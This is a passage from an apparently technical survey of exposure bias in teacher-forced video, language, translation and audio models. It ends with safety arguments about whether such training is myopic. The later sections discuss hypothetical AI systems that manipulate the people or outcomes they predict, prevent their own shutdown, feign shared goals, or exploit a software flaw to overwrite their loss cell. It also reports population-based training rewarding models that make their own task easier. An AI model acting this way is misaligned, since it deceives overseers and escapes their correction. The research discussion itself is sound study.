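Generating single frames takes more steps, so errors can build up more. The teacher-forced models lost three to four points when they switched to single frames, while Self Forcing lost almost nothing. The second row is a weak baseline, since Huang and colleagues themselves point out that distribution matching makes little sense on videos the model would not produce in use. But Self Forcing also beats the first row by almost four points on single frames.

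### Reopening the gradient

Self Forcing trains on the model's own output, but it is consequence-blind because it stops gradients at the cache. The frozen model processes the whole video, so it can correct an early frame that doesn't fit a later one. But the update treats the later frame as fixed, ignoring how a change to the early frame would have altered it. Gradients also can't flow between chunks through the hidden states, as they can between tokens in a language model trained with teacher forcing. Huang and colleagues acknowledged that this might limit what the model learns about long-range dependencies, and that quality declines in videos much longer than those in training.

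If the generator could match the frozen model exactly, the two estimates would agree everywhere and every gradient would be zero, with or without the cut. The cut matters because a small four-step generator can't match the frozen model exactly, so the missing gradients affect which errors training corrects.

Two methods from 2026 let gradients flow through different paths. *Self Gradient Forcing* (Zhuang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) restores only the hidden-state path. It first generates a video without gradients, then processes all the chunks again in parallel, which is possible because they now exist. In this second pass, the loss on later chunks trains the computation that writes earlier chunks into the cache, but the frames themselves stay fixed. Peak memory rose from 79 to 87 GB, whereas training ran out of memory when gradients could flow through the original cache. People preferred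 the new method to Self Forcing in all ten comparisons on videos of 60 or 240 seconds, by margins of 30 to 49 percentage points, with more than 1,900 judgments in total.

Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Connected Self Forcing*, went further by restoring part of the consequence term. Their method also sends the gradient from a later chunk through the cache into the frames of an earlier chunk, and then into the computation that generated those frames. To save memory, it follows only the direct link between two chunks and skips routes through the chunks in between. They tested it on 240-second videos after three kinds of preparatory training. "Quality" is the average of six VBench measures, and "movement" separately measures how much happens in the video.

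| Preparatory training | Measure | Self Forcing | Self Gradient Forcing | Connected Self Forcing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher forcing | Quality | 0.855 | 0.850 | 0.870 |
| | Movement | 0.713 | 0.920 | 0.554 |
| Consistency distillation | Quality | 0.842 | 0.841 | 0.852 |
| | Movement | 0.413 | 0.706 | 0.690 |
| ODE distillation | Quality | 0.843 | 0.851 | 0.853 |
| | Movement | 0.551 | 0.631 | 0.500 |

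Connected Self Forcing had the best quality in all three settings, but the differences were small and its videos had less movement in two of them. A video with little movement is easier to continue, so the reduced movement could be the same drift that moved the two-token model towards *a*. The evidence is too mixed to tell, because movement rose with Connected Self Forcing after consistency distillation, and Zhuang and colleagues argue that Self Forcing's high movement scores often come from scene jumps and distorted objects.

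Restoring more of the gradient did not improve quality further. When Zhang and colleagues kept the gradient connected across all the chunks at the selected denoising steps, average quality on 60-second videos was 0.853, compared with 0.854 for Self Forcing and 0.859 for Connected Self Forcing. But in their simple one-dimensional simulation, full backpropagation had clearly beaten Self Forcing.

### Teacher forcing in current video models

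Other researchers have changed different parts of the method. *Causal Forcing* attributes the method's faults to the preparatory stage, in which a generator that sees only the past learns from a model that sees the whole video. In *End-to-End Training for Autoregressive Video Diffusion via Self-Resampling*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) train without a second model. They add simulated versions of the model's own errors to real earlier frames, so the recorded next frame can still serve as the target and training can run in parallel. *Next Forcing* (2026) keeps true frames as context but trains the model to predict several future chunks at once.

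Teacher forcing sometimes works better than training on generated video. *PhysStream* (2026) compared three methods for videos of moving objects with the same computing budget, and teacher forcing came first on five of eight measures. On visual consistency between frames, Self Forcing scored 75.4 and teacher forcing scored 81.7. The comparison was not quite even, because the Self Forcing model received less information about the scene during training and had only four denoising steps. *Trajectory Forcing* (2026) still describes teacher forcing as the standard training stage for video models that generate in sequence. It also notes that color shifts and blurring have appeared even in models trained on their own output, so the mismatch in prefixes can't be the only cause.

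## How much harm exposure bias does: measurements since 2019

A short calculation has persuaded many people that language models must fail at long texts. If each token has a 1% chance of being wrong, a text of 100 tokens is free of errors with probability $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%. In general, an error rate of $e$ per token leaves a chance of

$$(1-e)^n$$

of getting all $n$ tokens right, which falls exponentially with length. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) credits the argument to Yann LeCun, a prominent critic of language models, among others.

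### What the calculation assumes

The calculation treats errors as independent. If all the errors instead fell in 2% of the texts, where half of the tokens were wrong, the average error rate would still be 1%, but 98% of the texts would be flawless. The calculation also assumes that a single wrong token permanently ruins the text.

Even where these assumptions hold, the formula gives only the chance that the model makes no errors. Exposure bias concerns what happens after the first error, because until then the model's own prefix is correct text, which is what it trained on. A model trained without limit on continuing from its own mistakes would still have a 37% chance of making no errors if its error rate on correct text stayed at 1%.

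*Beyond Exponential Decay* rejects the single error rate. It proposes that errors concentrate on $k$ key tokens, while grammar and context nearly determine the rest. The chance of a correct text is then about

$$(1-e_{\text{key}})^k\,(1-e_{\text{non}})^{n-k}$$

where $e_{\text{non}}$, the error rate on the other tokens, is close to zero. Concentration by itself changes little. Ten key tokens with a 10% error rate, in a text of 100 tokens with no other errors, give 35%. The difference appears in longer texts. If a text of 1,000 tokens still has only ten key tokens, the chance stays at 35%, but the original formula gives 0.004%.

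Recovery matters even more. *Faith and Fate* (2023), a paper on multi-step reasoning, considers a process that goes wrong with probability $\epsilon$ at each step and, once wrong, gets back on track with probability at most $c$. In the long run, its chance of being right is at most

$$\frac{c}{c+\epsilon}$$

With $\epsilon=0.01$ and $c=0.1$ this is 91%, however long the text.

A model in which the error rate rises is just as easy to write down. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) gives one in which each earlier error raises the later error rate, which then grows by a constant factor per step. An error rate that starts at 1% and grows by 1% of itself per step reaches 2.7% at step 100. The paper calls this a qualitative approximation and doesn't fit it to data. Because the algebra can support either conclusion, answering the question requires measurements.

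### Continuing real text and generated text

He, Zhang and colleagues (2019) tested directly for exposure bias in *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation*, later retitled *Exposure Bias versus Self-Recovery*. If reading its own text harms a model, it should write better after real text than after its own. If errors also accumulate, this advantage should grow as the prefix gets longer.

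A 16-layer transformer and a three-layer recurrent network were trained with teacher forcing on half of a large collection of Wikipedia articles, and the other half was kept for reference. Each test began with 20 tokens from a real article, followed by 20 to 60 more that were either real or generated by the model. The model then wrote another 20 tokens. EB-M is the score of these last 20 tokens when the preceding text was all real, divided by their score when it was partly generated, so a ratio of 1 means no harm.

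A second measure, EB-C, is based only on how far a model's next-word probabilities are from the true ones. Nobody knows the true probabilities for real text, so He and colleagues used the 16-layer transformer's probabilities as the true ones and trained a four-layer transformer on its output. EB-C is the small model's average distance from the true probabilities after its own prefixes, divided by its average distance after true prefixes. Crowd workers also rated continuations from 0 to 5 for quality and for consistency with the preceding text.

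| Ratio (above 1 means harm) | 20-token prefix | 60-token prefix |
|---|---|---|
| EB-M, BLEU | 0.998 | 1.001 |
| EB-M, backward BLEU (diversity) | 1.002 | 1.008 |
| EB-C, Jensen-Shannon divergence | 1.019 | 1.011 |
| Human rating, quality | 1.005 | 1.007 |
| Human rating, consistency | 1.038 | 1.033 |
| For comparison: BLEU, real prefix against the same prefix with its words shuffled | 1.059 | 1.102 |

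The loss was mostly between zero and 3%, and it didn't grow as the prefix got longer. Only backward BLEU showed a possible increase, and it was tiny. Human consistency ratings showed the largest gap, but part of it comes from the prefix itself, since it is harder to judge a continuation as fitting when the text before it is worse.

The transformer also partly recovered from corrupted prefixes. After a prefix of shuffled words, its text was clearly worse at first, but the drop in quality shrank as it wrote more. He and colleagues suggested that this ability counteracts exposure bias and keeps errors from accumulating.

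The two-token language shows a weakness in their ratios. Suppose a model predicts perfectly after *a* and badly after *b*. If it writes *b* as often as *b* appears in the data, EB-C is exactly 1, no matter how bad the predictions after *b* are. To reach 1.8, the model would have to write *b* 90% of the time. He and colleagues built a similar example and argued that teacher forcing is unlikely to produce such a model. They reasoned that a prefix the model handles badly is probably rare in the data, so the model should rarely write it. This argument is less convincing for long texts, where almost every prefix is new.

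A low ratio also doesn't show that a model writes well. He and colleagues acknowledged that a model that ignores its prefix would pass the test. In their comparison, a model trained entirely by an adversarial method, without teacher forcing, mostly scored below 1, meaning it did better on its own prefixes than on true ones. It still produced worse text than a teacher-forced model.

### Accumulated error over 512 tokens

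Arora, El Asri and colleagues (2022) reached the opposite conclusion in *Why Exposure Bias Matters*. They started from the equivalence between teacher forcing and behavior cloning, and found a way to measure the quantities in the imitation-learning bounds.

Let $o$ be the true next-token distribution, which they call the oracle, and let $p_\theta$ be the model's. The divergence $KL[o\|p_\theta]$ is the model's error at one prefix. They compare the error summed over the model's own prefixes with the average error on real ones:

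$$R(l)=\sum_{t=1}^{l}\mathbb E_{x_{<t}\sim p_\theta}\,KL[o\|p_\theta]\qquad\qquad \epsilon(l)=\frac1l\sum_{t=1}^{l}\mathbb E_{x_{<t}\sim o}\,KL[o\|p_\theta]$$

If the model predicts equally well from both kinds of prefix, $R(l)$ equals $l\,\epsilon(l)$. The excess error is the percentage by which $R(l)$ exceeds this value. In the worst case that imitation learning allows, $R(l)$ reaches $l^2\epsilon(l)$.

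Arora and colleagues tested the smallest version of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, which has 117 million parameters. The oracle was a copy of GPT-2 trained further on Wikipedia articles. GPT-2 continued each of 20,000 prompts, all 50 tokens long, until the text reached 512 tokens or ended by itself. Arora and colleagues also varied the decoding method, the rule for picking each token from the model's probabilities.

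| Decoding method | Excess error | Repetition of four-token sequences |
|---|---|---|
| Most likely token (greedy) | 61% | 0.90 |
| Beam search | 70% | 0.81 |
| Sampling from the likeliest tokens that make up 94% of the probability | 49% | 0.22 |
| Plain sampling | 39% | 0.19 |
| Sampling from the 100 likeliest tokens | 35% | 0.17 |
| Sampling with flattened probabilities | 25% | 0.16 |
| Human text | – | 0.03 |

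The excess grew roughly in proportion to length, and Arora and colleagues correctly describe the resulting growth in total error as near-quadratic. But the error was far below the worst case. An excess of 39% means 1.39 times the minimum, while the quadratic bound would allow 512 times the minimum at 512 tokens.

They also showed why standard evaluations miss the effect. Perplexity, the usual score for language models, measures error only on real prefixes. Its logarithm correlated almost perfectly with $\epsilon(l)$ (0.9997) but only weakly with the error per token on the model's own text (0.40).

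Arora and colleagues attribute the endless repetition of greedy decoding to exposure bias, but the decoding rule causes part of the harm. They reason that the model's training can't explain the differences between decoding methods, because $\epsilon(l)$ is the same for all of them. However, the decoding method changes which prefixes the model receives, and always taking the likeliest token produces text unlike anything in the data. The sampling results don't fit a simple account of compounding mistakes either. Flattening the probabilities gave the lowest excess, even though it makes the model choose unlikely tokens more often. Excluding the least likely 6% raised the excess from 39% to 49%.

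### Why the two studies disagree

He and colleagues worked with much shorter texts. Their main results use prefixes of up to 60 tokens, and they found nothing different with prefixes of 80 and 100 tokens. If the excess under plain sampling rises linearly from zero to 39% at 512 tokens, it is about 5% at 60 tokens. That is not far above the 1% to 3% they measured with EB-C, so length probably explains a good part of the disagreement.

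The two studies also measure distance differently. Arora and colleagues use the KL divergence, while EB-C uses the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which cannot exceed one bit. Suppose the true next word is certain and the model gives it a probability of 0.01. If that probability drops to 0.0001, the KL divergence rises from 6.6 to 13.3 bits, but the Jensen-Shannon divergence rises only from 0.96 to just under 1. A few prefixes where the model is badly wrong can therefore dominate the total of Arora and colleagues and leave EB-C almost unchanged.

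The choice of oracle may add to the gap, because the oracle was specially trained on Wikipedia and GPT-2 was not. A long passage from a real article makes the style obvious, which helps GPT-2 match the oracle's predictions. When GPT-2's own text drifts into another style, the oracle may keep predicting Wikipedia's. The excess would count this mismatch as accumulated error, even if the text were good. The oracle is also a teacher-forced model, so there is no more reason to trust its predictions on strange text than GPT-2's.

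Both studies found that a model predicts somewhat worse from its own text. Their results differ on whether this effect grows, and the larger figures come from longer texts and from decoding methods that He and colleagues deliberately left out.

### A failure to generalize

Earlier evidence for exposure bias didn't even test what happens when a model reads its own output. In *Rethinking Exposure Bias in Adversarial Language Modeling*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2019) had small recurrent networks complete news sentences. The longer the given beginning, the lower the BLEU score of the result, and the decline was steeper for new sentences than for sentences from the training data. They took this as a sign of exposure bias. But the beginnings were real text in both cases, so the comparison mostly measures how well the model generalizes from training data to new data, as He and colleagues objected.

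*Generalization in Generation* (Schmidt, 2019) argues that exposure bias as a whole is a problem of generalization. Training on true prefixes follows directly from maximum likelihood, and a model with enough capacity can learn to match its training data this way. In Schmidt's view, people who complain of exposure bias mean that the model does badly on texts outside the training data, judged by a standard other than likelihood that they usually don't state.

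Likelihood on test data can't serve as that standard. Suppose a model gives the same probability to a sensible new sentence and to "I don't know" repeated three times. If neither is in the test set, both lower the test score by the same amount. Schmidt therefore regards scheduled sampling and similar remedies as forms of regularization, which keeps a model from fitting its training data too closely.

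This agrees with the parsing experiments on scheduled sampling, where Bengio and colleagues couldn't separate the two explanations either. The source of the prefixes still matters, because the unfamiliar texts a model must handle are mostly its own, and anyone can generate those in any quantity and train on them. Tianxing He and colleagues added that Schmidt offers no way to measure the problem.

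### Hallucination in translation

Wang and Sennrich (2020), in *On Exposure Bias, Hallucination and Domain Shift in Neural Machine Translation*, found that a wrong word can still do lasting damage to a translation of unfamiliar material, even though the model has the source sentence to guide it. They trained a German-English transformer on medical texts and tested it on texts about computing and law, on the Koran and on film subtitles. Evaluators counted hallucinations, which are translations that are at least partly fluent but unrelated to the source. For example, the system translated "Wir haben ihn gefunden" ("We found him") as "Do not pass it".

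With the better baseline, 1% of translations of medical text were hallucinations, compared with 33% on other subjects. Minimum risk training, which trains on the model's own translations, lowered the 33% to 26%. BLEU on medical text barely changed (58.9 before and 58.8 after), so an ordinary test would have shown no benefit.

To find out how hallucinations persist, Wang and Sennrich compared the probabilities that the model gave to correct translations with those it gave to random medical sentences of the same length. On unfamiliar subjects, the correct translation was clearly more probable only for the first few tokens. After that, the two were about equally probable because the model relied on the preceding words and made too little use of the source, so a translation that started wrong tended to stay wrong. On medical text, the correct translation had a much larger advantage at the start,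 so hallucinations rarely began.

This also explains why keeping more candidates in beam search can make translations worse. When the search kept 50 candidates instead of one, fewer hallucinations were discarded because of their unlikely first words, and the share of hallucinations rose from 27% to 39%. After minimum risk training, the share rose from 24% to 32%.

Most of the hallucinations remained, and the experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the prefixes, because minimum risk training also takes into account how each token affects the rest of the output and optimizes a different measure.

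### Audio tokens

Della Libera, Subakan and Ravanelli (2025), in *Autoregressive Speech Enhancement via Acoustic Tokens*, found a much larger effect in models that remove noise from speech. A codec turns the noisy recording into tokens, the model predicts the clean tokens in order, and a decoder turns those back into sound. They measured errors by comparing an automatic transcript of the result with one of the clean original. The last column gives results for a model that never reads its own output.

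| Word error in % | True prefixes | Own prefixes | Own prefixes, after five final epochs without teacher forcing | No use of earlier output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EnCodec tokens | 18.3 | 37.5 | 24.0 | 30.2 |
| DAC tokens | 27.3 | 56.0 | 31.7 | 31.2 |
| WavLM tokens | 20.8 | 27.7 | 22.8 | 22.4 |

When the model had to read its own tokens, errors doubled with EnCodec and DAC but rose less with WavLM's simpler tokens. Della Libera and colleagues point out that EnCodec and DAC need several tokens for each moment of sound, four in this case. If each token independently has a 5% chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one of the four is wrong is about 19%.

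The first column overstates what better training could achieve. As in the speech experiment with scheduled sampling, the true previous token reveals much of the answer, and no model has that token when it is in use. The last column is a fairer comparison. With teacher forcing alone, reading their own tokens made all three models worse than one that ignores its earlier output. The five final epochs reversed most of this harm, but only the EnCodec model then benefited from reading its earlier output.

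### Long reasoning and long documents

Models that reason at length before they answer write far more than the 512 tokens that Arora and colleagues studied. In *Backtracking When It Strays*, Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026) studied a 4-billion-parameter model trained by teacher forcing on the reasoning of much larger models. They compared its next-token probabilities after its own reasoning with those after a teacher's reasoning on the same problem. The difference grew steadily with length, which they interpret as accumulating error.

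The evidence is weaker than it looks, because two correct solutions in different words also call for different next tokens, and the predictions should differ more as the solutions move further apart. The larger models' predictions diverged in the same way when they read the two texts. Wang and colleagues treat this as a separate problem, in which the teacher gives poor guidance on a student's text, but any model would show something similar when reading two different texts. Measuring exposure bias would require showing that the student's predictions become less correct.

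In one recent case, a model trained on its own output did worse than one trained on correct output. Hu and Ji (2026), in *S2LMR*, studied a retriever, a model that finds the passages needed to answer a question. It picks one passage at a time and adds each pick to the query for the next. They trained one version on its own earlier picks and a matched version on the correct ones, then tested both on questions that require three facts from a very long document.

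At the training length, the two methods were within 0.04 of each other in the share of questions for which the retriever found all the facts. As the number of passages grew from 100 to 400,000 (about 10 million tokens), the share of fully correct results for the version trained on its own picks fell from 99.4% to 88.0%. With 400,000 passages, that version ranked a wrong passage above the right one in 12% of examples, compared with 4% for the matched version. Hu and Ji attribute the worse results to training examples in which an earlier pick was wrong, because the model then learns from a faulty history. Exposure bias also has little time to build up over only three picks, so training on the model's own picks had little to correct.

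### What decides the size of the effect

The measured harm ranges from undetectable to a doubling of errors. Length explains part of the variation, but the audio and translation results show that a good input matters too. A model can still predict correctly after a mistake if the source determines the output and the model uses it, but a model that relies on its own previous words instead repeats and extends its mistakes.

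What counts as harm depends on how much error is tolerated. In He and colleagues' study, readers rated a paragraph that had wandered from the original article almost as highly as one that had not, since many continuations are acceptable. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) allows for some error by counting an output as successful if it falls within a set distance of a reference, but it assumes that later tokens never undo an error, which is more plausible for a serial number than for an essay.

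Arithmetic leaves little room for error, and a wrong prefix can do harm there even when it should be irrelevant. The last digit of a product depends only on the last digits of the two factors. Yet in *Language Models Do Hard Arithmetic Tasks Easily* (2024), models predicted it more accurately after the correct earlier digits than after digits they had generated themselves. The paper suggests that a model may represent internally that the answer so far is wrong and then continue it as a wrong answer. Teacher forcing would encourage this if mistakes in the training data tend to be followed by more mistakes.

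In the formula from *Faith and Fate*, the error rate represents the model's quality and the chance of recovery represents its ability to correct itself, so the effects of the two can be compared. The table gives the probability that the model is right at a given step, assuming the chance of recovery is exactly as stated.

| Error rate per step | Chance of recovery per step | Right at step 100 | Right at step 1,000 |
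|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0 | 37% | 0.004% |
| 1% | 1% | 57% | 50% |
| 1% | 10% | 91% | 91% |
| 0.1% | 0 | 90% | 37% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 94% | 91% |
| 0.1% | 10% | 99% | 99% |

If a model can't recover from mistakes, cutting its error rate to a tenth only lets it run about ten times as long before it fails. Even a small chance of recovery keeps the result above a fixed minimum at any length. So for long outputs, the most useful thing to measure is how often a model recovers from a mistake. Of the studies above, only the one by He and colleagues tested recovery directly, using shuffled Wikipedia text and models far smaller than today's.

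## The argument that teacher-forced training is myopic, 2019 to 2023

From 2019, several AI safety researchers argued that the missing consequence term, which may look like a defect to a developer who wants better long texts, could also be a protection. Suppose a system predicts share prices and investors read its predictions. It can lower its error by predicting better, or by publishing predictions that make investors easier to predict. If training rewards the second method, the system has a reason to influence people, and a more capable system will find more ways to do so. A system has less reason to influence people if training never rewards it for changing what it has to predict.

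### Two channels of influence

Abram Demski's *Partial Agency* (2019) begins with game theory. In the game of chicken, two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver's strategy affects the result directly, through what the driver does, and indirectly, because an opponent who knows the strategy will adapt to it. If the opponent knows that a driver never swerves, that driver usually wins. In a Nash equilibrium, the standard solution of such a game, each player chooses the best response to the others and treats their behavior as fixed, which leaves out the indirect effect. Demski compares this to putting a stop-gradient on the indirect effect.

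A predictor can have the same two channels. Its loss can be written as $L(\theta,\theta)$, where the parameters in the first argument determine how good each prediction is and those in the second determine which inputs it receives. For a loss on sampled text, the gradient through the first argument is the direct term and the gradient through the second is the consequence term. Demski claimed that supervised learning, which trains on examples with known answers, reinforces only the first channel even when the second exists.

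Suppose a network's answer to one question can change the next question. A slightly worse first answer adds 0.1 bits of loss but makes the second question a full bit easier. The total loss would fall by 0.9 bits, but training doesn't reinforce the trick. The update after the first question weakens the parts of the network that gave the worse answer. The update after the second question strengthens the parts that answered it, regardless of what made the question easier. Other parts of the network can also benefit from the easier question without having contributed to the extra loss on the first. Demski likens them to parasites, which share the reward until the parts that made the question easier lose their influence. The trick can survive if the same parts happen to produce both answers, but Demski considered this fragile. Reinforcement learning doesn't have this problem because it tracks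 which earlier actions led up to a reward.

One commenter traced the effect to the assumption that training examples are independent of each other. Demski replied that the argument holds without that assumption. Solomonoff induction, an idealized predictor, doesn't assume independence. It combines the predictions of all computable hypotheses, giving more weight to those that have predicted better so far. If a leading hypothesis predicts less accurately now in order to make later data more predictable, other hypotheses can predict the later data just as well without the earlier loss of accuracy. They gain weight until the first hypothesis can no longer shift the combined prediction.

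Demski offered this as rough intuition and asked whether anyone could formalize it. For gradient training, part of the answer is that no update contains the consequence term if the software treats the inputs as constants.

### A forecast that changes the outcome

Suppose that a public forecast gives the probability $p$ that the shops will run out of flour. The higher the forecast, the more people rush to buy flour, so the true probability becomes

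$$f(p)=0.2+0.6p$$

A forecast is accurate only if $p=f(p)$, which happens at 0.5. This is called a fixed point. The expected log loss is $L(p)=-f(p)\ln p-(1-f(p))\ln(1-p)$, and the direction that lowers it has two parts:

$$-\frac{dL}{dp}=\underbrace{\frac{f(p)-p}{p(1-p)}}_{\text{direct term}}+\underbrace{0.6\,\ln\frac{p}{1-p}}_{\text{consequence term}}$$

With a stop-gradient on $f(p)$, only the direct term remains. It moves the forecast toward the true probability, so training settles at 0.5. Retraining on the latest outcomes has the same effect. A first forecast of 0.9 makes the true probability 0.74, a forecast of 0.74 makes it 0.64, and a forecast of 0.64 makes it 0.59.

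The consequence term pushes the forecast away from 0.5, because an event is easier to predict when it is nearly certain to happen or not to happen. Near 0.5, this term is one and a half times as strong as the direct term. The full loss is lowest at a forecast of about 0.84 or, by symmetry, 0.16.

| Forecast | True probability | Loss of an accurate forecast of that probability, in bits | Extra loss from misreporting | Total |
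|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.96 | 0.02 | 0.98 |
| 0.84 | 0.70 | 0.88 | 0.08 | 0.96 |
| 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.27 | 1.05 |

The best-scoring forecast is wrong, and it also makes a shortage more likely. With a squared-error score, the best forecast is more extreme, at 0 or 1, although the true probability is 0.2 or 0.8 respectively.

Under a proper scoring rule, such as log loss or squared error, a forecaster does best by reporting its real belief, provided that the report doesn't affect the outcome. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, showed that if the report does affect the outcome, the best-scoring report is almost never a fixed point, meaning a forecast that matches the true probability once its own effect is included. This result excludes reports of exactly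 0 or 1 and relies on mild assumptions about the form of the effect. It applies even when the effect is weak. If the accurate forecast is 0.7 and each point added to the forecast raises the true probability by only 0.2 points, the forecaster gets the best expected log loss by reporting 0.75, although the true probability is then 0.71.

When there are only two outcomes, a different scoring rule can make the best-scoring report arbitrarily accurate, but the rules that do this are impractical because they make errors near some probabilities matter exponentially more than errors near others. No proper scoring rule can do this in general with three or more outcomes, and a language model's vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens. In 948 simulated cases with five outcomes, the average Euclidean distance between the best-scoring report and the resulting probabilities was 0.10.

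The alternative is to keep the scoring rule and remove the consequence term. *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions* (Treutlein and Hudson, 2023) showed that several kinds of training do this, including a common form of online training in which the system makes a forecast, the world produces an outcome, and the gradient treats that outcome as a constant. If this training converges, it converges to a fixed point. But a policy gradient such as REINFORCE includes the consequence term and so leads back to 0.84, as does learning the average score of each possible forecast and then picking the best one.

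An accurate forecast can still cause harm. Oesterheld and colleagues give the example of a newspaper's AI that forecasts a bank run, with fixed points at 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. Repeated retraining moves a forecast just below 0.6 to 0.1, and one just above 0.6 to 0.9, where the bank probably fails. Both final forecasts are accurate. The stop-gradient ensures that training doesn't favour an outcome for being easy to predict, but the outcome then depends on where training started. Treutlein and Hudson therefore considered it safest to use such systems only to forecast things the systems can't influence.

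### Three meanings of "myopic"

Teacher forcing on recorded text is an extreme case, since the text is finished before training begins and no prediction can change it. But people who called language models myopic often meant something else. *How LLMs are and are not myopic*, a post published in July 2023, distinguished three meanings of the term. It appeared under the name janus, but janus is also credited in it as a reviewer, so it is unclear who wrote it. According to a note at the end, the ideas came from a person and GPT-4 drafted most of the text.

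| Meaning | What such a model does | Does pretraining encourage it? |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive myopia | Doesn't think about the future | No |
| Value myopia | Cares only about the accuracy of its next prediction | No |
| Consequence-blindness | Takes no account of what its outputs will cause | Yes, if the model can't affect the training text |

Thinking ahead helps a model predict the next token, so pretraining doesn't encourage cognitive myopia. To predict a strong player's next chess move, for example, a model should work out the opponent's likely responses several moves ahead.

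Losses on later tokens train earlier computation through the hidden states, so teacher-forced training is not value-myopic. After reading "The Eiffel Tower", a model starts to retrieve facts about the tower, such as its location, although the next word is probably "is". The post's author inferred that a model will compute information for later tokens when the current one is easy to predict, and will sometimes predict the current token slightly less well in order to predict later ones better. The author had also tried using stop-gradients in attention to keep later losses from training earlier computation, in informal experiments without published figures.

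Only consequence-blindness remains, because the teacher-forcing loss has no term for the effects of the model's outputs. A model that really ignored its effects would act as if it could not influence anyone's decisions, including its own later ones. It would have no reason to use the strategies that safety researchers worry about most, such as gathering resources, preventing its own shutdown, or pretending to share its developers' goals until it could safely stop.

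### Oesterheld's toy model

In a comment on the post, Caspar Oesterheld separated the second and third meanings with a small model that needs no attention layers. The data are triplets $(x,z_1,z_2)$. The model must predict $z_1$ from $x$, and then $z_2$ from $x$ and $z_1$. It has three components:

$$y=f(x),\qquad \hat z_1=g_1(y),\qquad \hat z_2=g_2(y,z_1)$$

The shared component $f$ turns $x$ into an internal representation $y$. Then $g_1$ predicts $z_1$ from $y$, and $g_2$ predicts $z_2$ from $y$ and the true $z_1$, as in teacher forcing. The loss on $z_1$ trains $f$ and $g_1$, and the loss on $z_2$ trains $f$ and $g_2$.

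The component $g_1$ is myopic in both senses. Suppose that $z_2$ is always 0 when $z_1$ is 0, and hard to predict otherwise. Training doesn't push $g_1$ towards 0, because its output has no effect on $z_2$. The trained $g_1$ also won't include hints for $g_2$ in its output. Oesterheld's example uses Fibonacci numbers, where each number is the sum of the previous two. Let $z_1$ be the tenth number, 55, and $z_2$ the eleventh, 89, and suppose that $g_2$ is too small to compute 89 by itself. If $g_1$ output 55.0000000000034, then $g_2$ could get the ninth number, 34, from the last digits and add it to 55. But the hint makes $\hat z_1$ slightly wrong, so training removes it. Training would still remove it if $g_2$ received $g_1$'s output instead of the true value, since the loss on $z_2$ doesn't train $g_1$.

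The shared component $f$ is different, because both losses train it. If $y$ can hold only a limited amount of information, $f$ has to divide that capacity between the two predictions. Suppose that $x$ consists of two random bits and $y$ has room for one. The first bit matches $z_1$ 90% of the time, and the second always equals $z_2$. Passing on the first bit would reduce the loss on $z_1$ by 0.53 bits, while passing on the second would reduce the loss on $z_2$ by a full bit. When trained on both losses, $f$ therefore passes on the second bit, and the prediction of $z_1$ is no better than chance. If $y$ has room for two bits, $f$ can pass on both, and the two losses no longer conflict.

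David Krueger asked whether a model with infinite capacity would also sacrifice accuracy on the next token. Oesterheld replied that he thought it would not, and that the post didn't claim it would. The failure of value myopia thus depends on limited capacity, while consequence-blindness doesn't, because training gives even a small $f$ no incentive to change which $z_1$ the model predicts for the sake of $z_2$.

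The last point does depend on the prefix containing the true $z_1$. If $g_2$ received $\hat z_1$ instead and gradients could pass through it, the loss on $z_2$ would train $f$ to make $g_1$ produce outputs that make $z_2$ easier to predict. A stop-gradient at $\hat z_1$ would prevent this, as it did for the sampled token in the two-token language.

### Goals that training did not reward

These arguments concern what training reinforces, but the trained model might still pursue goals of its own. Demski acknowledged in 2019 that a network could come to contain a process that searches for ways to achieve some goal, and that this process could give myopic answers throughout training while valuing something more distant. The parasite argument is also weaker against such a process, because the same part makes the plan and benefits from it.

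Wei Dai objected in the comments that even a predictor trained on one question at a time might learn to interfere with the world. Training might produce a model whose goal is a low number in the memory cell that stores its loss. During training, the model would achieve this by answering well. Once it understood the computer it runs on, it might find an output that exploits a software flaw and overwrites the cell.

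Another commenter said they would be very surprised by this, because evolution gave animals an aversion to pain, which they can sense directly, rather than an explicit wish to spread their DNA, which would require a complicated model of the world. Training should likewise produce simple goals, defined by what the model receives as input. Dai replied that simple goals would do worse on sufficiently varied data, so enough further training might replace them with the memory-cell goal, although a deceptive model might appear first. A third commenter suggested that the goal could even shift after training. A model that has learned that accurate answers always match the contents of the cell might adopt the cell as its goal instead. Demski agreed that myopia is a weaker condition than the property sought in the post, which is that a predictor changes its beliefs to fit the world and never changes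 the world to fit its beliefs.

Nobody in this exchange had experimental results. The objection is sound as far as it goes, because gradient descent can't distinguish two models that make the same predictions on the training data. If one of them would behave differently elsewhere, the missing consequence term neither favors nor penalizes it. Which model training finds then depends on which kind is simpler or easier to reach. One commenter expected models that take all their effects into account to have the advantage, since ignoring some of them is mathematically odd. Demski replied that in the limit of long training, manipulators would lose anyway if manipulation made them less accurate. That answer doesn't cover a model that starts manipulating only after training ends.

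*Non-myopia stories* (2023) collects reasons why such a goal might arise. It uses "myopic" in another sense, for a model whose goals concern only what happens within the current training episode. A model can plan across a whole episode and still be myopic by that definition.

### Selection across training runs

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, showed that a second layer of training can reward influence that the first layer does not reward. They used population-based training, which trains many copies of a model in parallel. At regular intervals, the method replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%, then randomly varies settings such as the learning rate. The selection step compares only results, so it also favors a model that did well by making its own task easier.

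In the first of two very simple tests, a model predicts two random numbers that average zero, so the best prediction for both is zero. But if the model predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other becomes perfectly predictable at the next step. This wrong prediction adds about 0.25 to the squared error now but lowers the error at the next step. Models trained with ordinary gradient descent almost always predicted close to zero, as intended, while those trained with population-based training often learned to exceed 0.5, especially when the population was large.

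The second test is a prisoner's dilemma that a learner plays against its own previous move:

| Reward | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last time | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated last time | 0.5 | 0 |
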